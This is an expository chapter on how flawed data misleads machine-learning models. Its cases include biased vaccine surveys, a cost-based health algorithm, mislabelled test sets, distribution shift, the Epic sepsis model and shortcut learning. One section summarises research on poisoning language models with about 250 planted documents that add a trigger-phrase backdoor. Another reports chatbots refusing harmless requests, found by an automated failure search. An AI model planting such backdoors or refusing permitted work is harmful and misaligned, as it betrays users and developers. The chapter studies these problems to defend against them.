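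The errors came partly from who answered the surveys. Delphi-Facebook recruited active Facebook users and adjusted its results for age and gender, but not for education or race. People with no education beyond high school were less likely to be vaccinated, and they made up 21% of its adjusted sample but 39% of American adults. Household Pulse did adjust for education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points off, so those two factors can't explain the whole error. It could invite only the households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address, about 81% of the total. Ipsos recruited by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

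The Delphi-Facebook team had warned readers to treat its point estimates with caution, and said it had designed the survey for comparisons between places, groups and dates. A constant error would cancel out of such comparisons, but this one grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the trend. Its ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's in March, although this rose to 0.78 by May. The CDC's own counts suffered from reporting delays, but errors of up to 10%, the most that Bradley and colleagues considered, would be too small to explain a gap of 17 points.

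### Predicting the wrong thing

A third problem is that the label can measure something other than what the decision is about, even when the records are true and cover everyone who matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019; reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's data science course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) reports a case that affected millions of American patients.

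Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. Researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, together with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which served as a stand-in for illness.

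The model predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, demands at work and home, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. A larger model that predicted everyone's costs perfectly would have reproduced the gap in illness at the cut-off, because equally sick Black patients did cost less.

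To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Only the label differed:

| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
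| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so an evaluation based on cost would have ranked it last. Recorded diagnoses are also an imperfect label, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. The researchers therefore also compared measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at a given score.

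The researchers also ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This produced a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The change shows how far the original selection was from one based on illness, but no retrained model achieved it.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but their review corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Changing the label helped much more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with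 White patients at the same score, by 84%.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Developers usually judge a model on a test set, a collection of labelled cases kept out of training. If its labels are wrong too, a model can gain points for wrong answers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each flagged case selected for checking. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

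"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, reviewers confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 test images, or about 6%. That was an underestimate, because they had checked only images that software flagged as likely errors. Experts then examined a random sample of the remaining images and rejected 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. Some of these images showed objects from two categories, so a single label could not be fully right.

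When some of a test's labels are wrong, a system that always gives the true answer can't get a perfect score. If 6% of the labels are wrong, it scores 94%, and any system that scores 97% must be repeating at least half of the errors.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in 34 image models. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test, but it did on the mislabelled images alone. There, the large model NASNet came first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is inevitable, because no prediction can match both the wrong label and the right one. Still, the larger models had picked up more of the labellers' habits. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if the proportion of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

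The study did not establish whether size itself was the cause. Developers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on the same test, which may have favoured models that fit its quirks. The models are also old, and the finding doesn't show that small models are generally safer, but it does show that a bank with errors in its records could choose the worse of two models because that model had the higher test score.

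### Deliberate corruption

Language models learn from public web text, and anyone can publish on the web. An attacker might therefore plant documents that teach a model to behave badly when a prompt contains a particular phrase, an attack known as *data poisoning*. Larger models train on more text, so it seemed reasonable that an attacker would need to plant proportionally more. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data.

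Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that expectation in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the training text, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

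A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the behaviour, but 250 were enough for models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was no weaker in the largest model, although it was trained on over twenty times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which is a strength when the examples are good. Average test results would look normal because the behaviour appears only with the trigger.

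Gibberish does little harm, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Anthropic cautions that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and design an attack that survives the later stages of training. Even so, the experiments undermine the idea that enough good data makes a small amount of bad data harmless.

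### Using compute to clean the data

Developers can also use compute to find bad records. Northcutt and colleagues' software compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not see that label in training, and flags the cases where the two disagree most. This reduced the number of cases that people had to check, often by as much as 90%. Human review was still necessary because reviewers confirmed only 51% of the flagged errors on average, and the experts' review of ImageNet showed how many errors the software had missed.

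The method works when wrong labels stand out against a majority of right ones, but the false defaults from the rural branches wouldn't. A model trained on those files gives every such customer a 28% chance of default, so it can't separate the false defaults from the genuine ones. Planted documents raise a similar difficulty. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) warns that large-scale filtering by rules can miss many of them and remove legitimate text, while checking each document by hand is virtually impossible at that scale.

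Correcting an error that runs through the data requires a trusted reference from outside the data. For the vaccine surveys, this was the CDC's dose counts, and for the health algorithm it was blood tests. The reference can be far smaller than the data it corrects. The bank could pick 400 of the rural loans at random and trace the actual payments through its accounts. If 10% of those customers had defaulted, the bank would know the true rate to within about three percentage points and would see that 28% was wrong. A program could then use the 400 checked cases to look for the kinds of record that the conversion had damaged, and apply what it found to every file the bank holds.

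References contain mistakes as well. The experts who re-examined ImageNet agreed at first on only 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. Sometimes the reference doesn't exist until somebody pays to create it. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of them and wait. In the example with 10,000 applicants, 30% of those refused would have defaulted. At the earlier figures of €1,000 profit per repaid loan and €9,000 loss per default, the bank would lose about €400,000 on 200 such loans and learn the default rate among refused applicants to within about six percentage points.

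## When conditions differ from the training data

Even if a bank corrected every false default in its files, it would know only how its past customers behaved, and it has to decide about next month's applicants. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the data a model learned from and that of the data it is used on. How much damage a shift does and whether more computing power can repair it depend on what has changed.

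### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a record, such as a loan application, and y the outcome. The probability of meeting a given record together with a given outcome can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases with record x, and P(x | y) is the probability of record x among cases with outcome y.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a city bank opens branches in farming country. Farmers with a given record repay as often as before, but many more farmers now apply. If the model decides 95% of salaried applicants correctly and 75% of farmers, its accuracy is 94% when farmers are 5% of applicants and 85% when they are half. The model was always weak on farmers, but too few had applied for the bank to notice. More records from farmers would help, and a larger model trained on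 them might too.

In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an illness becomes rarer, but the people who have it show the same symptoms. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, the test raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. If only 20 are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and about 16% are right. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not detect the drop.

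A hospital can correct for label shift with very little computation. An alarm from this test multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4 (69%), and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49 (about 16%). The hospital can work out the new rate of illness it needs from the share of patients who test positive, which is 26% when a fifth of them are ill and 11.6% when a fiftieth are. The correction gives doctors the right probability for each alarm, but it doesn't make the test better at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

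In *concept drift*, P(y | x) itself changes. Suppose interest rates rise, and the default rate among households with a certain record goes from 5% to 15%. Extra training on the old files only gives a more exact estimate of the old 5%. Concept drift is also harder to notice than covariate shift, because a bank can see covariate shift in the applications as they arrive but has to wait for loan outcomes, which may take years, to see concept drift.

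### A limit on the error in a new setting

In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived a limit on how badly a yes/no model can do when its developer trains it in one setting, the source, and uses it in another, the target:

target error ≤ source error + distance + λ

Two rules that this type of model could learn may disagree more often in the source than in the target, or the reverse. The distance is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates over all pairs of such rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one of these rules can achieve across both settings.

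The city bank example shows why the limit holds. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 4% of city applicants, and the best shared rule is wrong about 3% in the city and 5% in the country, which add up to a λ of 8%. Wherever the model and the rule disagree, one must be wrong, so they disagree on at most 7% of city applicants. If the distance is 10 percentage points, they disagree on at most 17% of country applicants. The rule is wrong about 5% of country applicants, so the model can be wrong about at most 22%, which is 4 + 10 + 8.

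More compute can lower the source error. Halving it to 2% would lower the limit to 20%, but the other 18 points depend on how the country differs from the city. The bank can estimate the distance from country applications alone, but estimating λ also requires knowing who repaid. A more flexible type of model can learn more rules, so the best shared rule may improve, but more pairs of rules can disagree, so the distance may grow. The 22% is an upper limit, and the actual error in the country might be close to 4%.

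*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) examines how small a harmful shift can be, proving a lemma about any system that fails on at least one case. Suppose one such case is given a probability of η and every other probability is multiplied by 1 − η. The system now fails at least a fraction η of the time. Yet the probability of any event has changed by at most η, so for a small η the old and new distributions are almost the same.

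Majumdar's theorem requires a shift larger than the failure rate that a claim of general competence allows, so his conclusion that arbitrarily small shifts can invalidate such a claim is too strong. By the same arithmetic, a shift that changes no probability by more than η can't raise the error rate by more than η. The lemma also relies on someone choosing the shift with a known failure in mind, whereas a shift that happens by itself could just as well move applicants away from the cases a model gets wrong. The lemma shows that no system with a remaining failure is safe from every shift, but we can learn very little from it about the shifts a bank is likely to meet. Those shifts can also be large, as when the new branches raised the share of farmers by 45 percentage points.

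### What happens when models grow

The first evidence about actual shifts came from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs, known as ImageNet-V2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too.

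Later studies of image models found the same pattern so often that it became known as "accuracy on the line". Plotting each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar images gives points that fall close to a line, with better models further along it. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most changes to the models or their training left the line where it was, and only more diverse training data clearly improved performance on unfamiliar images.

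Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training, and compared each one's loss on ordinary text with its loss on test questions. A short formula described the relationship well:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection of text can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. When the researchers changed the training text, the curve moved substantially. Changing the architecture or the way the model divides text into tokens usually moved it only a little, and model size had little or no effect.

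Larger models usually still do better on the test questions, because they reach a lower loss on ordinary text, and the loss on the questions falls with it. But two models trained on the same text to the same loss should do about equally well on the questions, even if one is much larger. The researchers trained small models for the study, with around 420 million parameters, although they added published models to the comparison. They also had no matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar tests like the two sets of photographs, so the study measures how skill carries over from text to tasks more than how models cope with a changed population.

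In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) found that search models' loss on kinds of search they had not been trained on fell steadily as the models grew from 0.5 million to 87 million parameters. They trained the models to match web queries with relevant passages, then tested them on 18 English collections and a combined set of Chinese shopping, video, medical and news searches.

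Loss on unfamiliar searches fell more gradually than loss on familiar ones, but more training data helped the unfamiliar searches more. In the Chinese experiments, the formula that Liu and colleagues fitted implies that an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 0.96 on unfamiliar searches, compared with 0.07 on familiar ones. They attribute the higher minimum to uneven labelling in the unfamiliar test sets, so some of it may reflect incorrect labels. Their models were also tiny by current standards, which makes the estimated minimums uncertain.

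### The sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a logistic regression model that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a sepsis risk score. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

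Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its AUC, the ranking score used in the radiotherapy example, on which random guessing would get 0.5. Epic's documentation and other published data had put the model's AUC at 0.76 to 0.83, but it scored 0.63 in Michigan, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

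In practice, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. That works out at roughly 6,900 alerts, about 840 of them correct, and about 1,700 missed sepsis cases.

Some of the gap came from measuring a different outcome, not from a different mix of patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already begun to suspect an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external tests of the model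 gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and it let hospitals tune the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had tuned the model and put it into use. To compare them, the researchers set the alert level at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

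| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Alert level (0–100) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The first version ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. But the same alert level still performed differently from site to site. If Michigan had used Emory's alert level of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet four in five of its alerts were false, largely because so few of its patients had sepsis.

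Every site had tuned the model, so the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues can't separate the benefit of local data from that of the new design. The alerts may also have inflated the results, because a doctor who sees one may order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. However, the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

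In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later ones. For the same patients and scores, its AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under the one for public health monitoring.

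The result also depended on which patients the researchers counted. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. At an alert threshold that caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, 11.4% of alerts were right in a population where 2.9% had sepsis. If 20% had sepsis and nothing else changed, about half of the alerts would be right. The lower AUC among admitted patients suggests that more than the sepsis rate would change, because sick people without sepsis are probably harder to distinguish from those with it.

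These studies show that hundreds of thousands of cases from some hospitals can be a poor guide to how well a model will work in another. They don't test computing power directly, since logistic regression and boosted trees need little of it.

### Broad data or simple models

Developers who expect conditions to change get conflicting advice. Some recommend broader training data, because an unfamiliar case becomes familiar once the data include others like it. Broader data make the source more like the target, which reduces the distance between them in the limit on target error. The experiments with images, language models and search all support this for covariate shift, and in all of them the training data mattered at least as much as model size.

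Broad training data helps less when the same record means different things in different places, and it cannot include future outcomes. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain record have sepsis at one hospital and 15% at another of the same size. A model trained on both, without knowing which hospital a patient is in, will estimate 10%, which is wrong for both. Tuning the model on a much narrower set of local data can fix this.

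The opposite advice is to use simpler models when the setting keeps changing. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that a high-capacity model fits temporary patterns in its training data, including shortcuts that work only at one hospital, and performs worse when those patterns disappear. He accepts that large models perform better where the rules are fixed, as in board games and protein folding, and says that Sutton's argument for computation applies only in such settings.

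In his best example, he trained several models on 75,088 loans that the American company LendingClub made in 2011 and 2012, and tested them on 668,651 loans from 2015 and 2016. The AUC of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, fell from 0.720 to 0.681. The AUC of a logistic regression with eight fields chosen by experts rose by 0.020. The regression's lowest AUC in any period was 0.674, so it must have reached at least 0.694 on the latest loans, higher than the transformer.

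His hospital example is weaker. Lukas predicted deaths among intensive care patients with a neural network and with a logistic regression that used nine selected facts. Both learned from the earliest period and then faced two later ones:

| Period | Logistic regression, AUC | Neural network, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

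He counts this in the simple model's favor because its AUC hardly changed. But the neural network ranked patients better in both later periods, and a hospital choosing between the two would care about that. The drop from 0.954 could still do harm if the hospital had planned around that figure. If 0.954 is the network's score on the same records it learned from, though, part of the drop is ordinary overfitting, which would also show up with new patients from 2014. The network also had many more facts about each patient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

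Lukas also reviewed 15 fields and reports that simple models did better in eight of the ten where conditions change. He judged those fields mainly by how little performance dropped, so some of those results have the same weakness. One of the eight is sepsis, where he treats Epic's first model as complex. But that model was a logistic regression, and the more complex version that replaced it did better at all four health systems, although local tuning may explain some of that.

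A laboratory experiment suggests that having the right structure matters more than being simple. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) trained small transformers to work out a formula from a few example points and then predict another point. In the simplest version, the points lay on a straight line. With slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1, the average squared error was about 0.000009. With values between −10 and 10, the error rose to 27, not far below the roughly 44 that a program would get by always answering zero. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, still gave exact answers.

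Training for longer and on more varied examples changed the size of the errors but did not remove the failure. Naim and colleagues traced part of the failure to a step near the end of the network that keeps its output within fixed limits. Least squares succeeded because the points lay on a line. Real applicants don't follow a known formula, so a bank can't assume a simple model has the right structure.

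Lukas argues more convincingly that if records stop being useful after a few years, a developer can only collect so many before the old ones expire. For intensive care, he estimates that records stay useful for three years and that 7,000 suitable stays are available each year, which gives about 21,000 in total. His own rule of thumb is that a model needs at least 1,200, so the data seem sufficient at first. He claims that changing conditions raise the requirement far above this minimum, but that is unproven. Fraud is a clearer case, because fraudsters adapt and he estimates that records lose their value in less than a year. More computing power can extract more from existing records, but developers still have to wait for new outcomes.

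His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the wider theory, is to train a simple model and a complex one on the same older cases, compare them on later cases, and use the complex one only if it does clearly better. The bank could train both on loans from 2015 to 2019 and test them on loans from 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted many borrowers' incomes. This would show which model performed better after that change, though the next change may be different.

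## When a model relies on a misleading correlation

A model can fail because it has seen too few cases like the one it faces, or because it learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a neural network that seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed from hospital to hospital. These markers predicted pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

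Researchers call such a link a *spurious correlation*. It holds in the training data, but nothing ensures that it will hold elsewhere. A model that relies on one has learned a *shortcut*. The X-ray network could score well on new images from the same hospitals, where the markers would still be present, but fail at a hospital that used different markers.

### How a shortcut lowers the average error

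Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a set of artificial photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background misclassifies only the exceptions, so it scores 95% on images like these.

To expose such a rule, researchers divide the images into four groups by bird and background and report accuracy in the group where the model does worst. This *worst-group accuracy* is 0% for the background rule.

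A rule that recognised every bird by its shape would score 100%, but training may not find one because birds can be small or half hidden. Suppose the visible shape indicates the right bird only 90% of the time, whatever the background. In 1,000 images, the background is right and the shape wrong in 95 cases (10% of 950), and the reverse is true in 45 (90% of 50). When the two cues disagree, the background is therefore more reliable. The best possible rule for these two cues follows the background every time, and more computing power can only bring a model closer to that rule.

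If the shape were right 98% of the time, the counts would be 19 and 49, and the best rule would follow the shape. So whether the shortcut gives the lowest average error depends on how reliable each cue is in the training data. Someone who will only see similar images, and cares equally about all of them, has no reason to avoid the background rule. The rule does harm when the backgrounds change, or when the exceptions it gets wrong are people.

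### Why training finds the easier cue first

A model can also learn a shortcut when the true cue is perfectly reliable. With the loss −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, each image pushes the model's output towards that answer with strength 1 − p. At the start p is about 0.5 for every image, so all the images push about equally hard. Out of 1,000 images, 950 push the model to rely on the background and 50 push the other way, so its reliance on the background grows.

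This continues until the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on matching images and 0.05 on exceptions. The 950 matching images then push with a total strength of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the 50 exceptions push back with an equal strength of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, although the model has learned nothing about birds. All 1,000 images still push it to learn the shape, but their combined push has dropped from 500 to 95.

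LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this effect can keep a small network from learning the true rule. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries are the same or different, so neither entry is useful without the other. The third entry, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases.

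The network can use the third entry on its own, so that entry's weight grows exponentially from very early in training. The true rule requires a combination of two entries and is much weaker at first. Once the network is confident about the matching cases, those cases produce smaller corrections, and the network learns little of the true rule. If λ is small enough, the network gets nearly all the matching cases right and nearly all the exceptions wrong. This happens even when the same amount of training would be enough to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

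More training can help when exceptions are common enough. In simulations with a larger λ, parts of the network began to pick up the true rule after about 500 steps, although the network kept the shortcut too. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified case with a single unit, in which the true rule grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This value is about 0.40 when 10% of cases are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the true rule takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case. More computing power can overcome the shortcut here, but the amount needed rises as exceptions become rarer.

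The simulated network saw new examples at every step, but a real training set is finite, so a large model can also lower its loss by memorising the exceptions one at a time. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found signs of this in a model trained to recognise toxic online comments. The corrections from the majority of comments soon vanished, while those from a minority group started high but eventually faded too. Standard models scored 90.6% on comments like those in training and 53.3% on the group where they did worst, so little of what they had learned from the exceptions carried over to new ones.

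### Equal scores, different behaviour

If every bird in both the training and the test images stood on a matching background, the background rule and the shape rule would each score 100%. The data would not favour either rule, so which one the model learned might depend on its design or its random starting weights. Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the test score don't determine which of several rules the model has learned, even though those rules give different results in use.

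In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. In 90% of the training lists, the largest number and the sum were both odd or both even, so a network could usually answer correctly with the shortcut of checking only the largest number. The researchers trained the same network 30 times with different random seeds. On lists where the shortcut worked, the networks ended up about 99% accurate on average. On 2,048 lists where it always gave the wrong answer, 23 of the 30 reached 100% accuracy at some point in training. A test using only lists where the shortcut worked would hardly have distinguished these 23 from the seven that never did.

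Much larger models can differ just as widely. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text. Such a model classifies a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and picking the closest match. The researchers measured general accuracy with ImageNet and worst-group accuracy with two other tests.

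In one of these, CelebA, the task is to identify whether a person's hair is blond. Its only misleading attribute is gender, because few of the blond people in the photographs are men. In the other, UrbanCars, the task is to identify whether a car is a city type such as a sedan or a country type such as a pickup. Its artificial images contain two misleading attributes, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow.

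Two of the models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 86.4% and 31.2%. Guessing between the two types of car would get about 50% in every group, so the second model did worse than chance on its worst group. A buyer who compared only the ImageNet scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

### Whether larger models help the worst group

Sarridis and colleagues then asked which properties of a model went with good results. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They also compared larger and smaller models from the same family that had the same training data and image settings:

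| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change in the larger matched model | Comparisons that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points | 25 / 1 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points | 10 / 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points | 12 / 13 |

Larger models were almost always better on ImageNet. When there were two misleading attributes, model size had no detectable relation to worst-group accuracy, but the amount of training data did. The pattern within UrbanCars is similar. The correlation between accuracy and model size was 0.52 on images where background and object both matched the car, but only 0.16 on images where both conflicted with it. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively.

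The average fall of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size generally harms the worst group. Results went up about as often as down, and the swings were large. In one family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the model grew. The 26 comparisons also come from only 11 sets of models, so they are not independent. Nine of the comparisons involve SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families trained on Google's WebLI images, and in these accuracy fell by about 15 points on average. In the other 17, it rose by about 1.5 points on average. The study still gives good reason to doubt that size alone protects the worst group.

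The quality of the training data may matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered collection of about two billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but the two averages cover models of different designs. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated collection of similar size, averaged only 49.7%, so a developer can't count on any particular kind of filtering to help.

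All 194 models belong to the broad type that began with OpenAI's CLIP, and the largest has 3.6 billion parameters. The researchers did not train them further for the task. Larger models, or ones trained further on a bank's or a hospital's own cases, might behave differently.

### Shortcuts in language models

Chatbots provide evidence from much larger systems. After training a language model on general text, developers train it further on collections of example requests and responses, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these "chunks" of data also teach accidental patterns. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

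The researchers built an automatic search to find such failures. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a large list of possible prompt features, such as being in Russian or using technical terms. In each round, one language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The model under test answers them, and another language model grades every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the failure. Features from the highest-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round. The researchers typically ran 15 of these searches in parallel and kept the top results.

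The researchers searched six commercial models and one open model, Tülu 3, for five kinds of failure. For each model and kind of failure, they examined 75 of the prompts the search found. In the search for unjustified refusals, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1 failed on all 75 prompts. The failure rate was 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's top model at the time. But in the search for unnecessary computer code, Opus 4.5 did no better than the smaller Claude models, failing on 32% of prompts, compared with 28% for Haiku and 15% for Sonnet.

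These percentages come from a search designed to find failures, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. But the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version, with the average failure rate usually staying in the tens of percent. Adding the standing instructions that Anthropic gives its public chatbots greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. The developers have since replaced all these commercial models with newer ones.

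Companies rarely publish their chatbots' training data, but the developers of Tülu 3 did, so Murray and colleagues could search it for causes of the model's behavior. One collection contained about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that corrected it. Tülu 3 learned to deny true premises as well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he had not invented it.

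The researchers confirmed the cause by training new versions of the model. The 250 examples had shown it when to object but not when to agree, and removing them made it deny fewer true facts. Adding questions with true premises and helpful answers also reduced these denials. Every version still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

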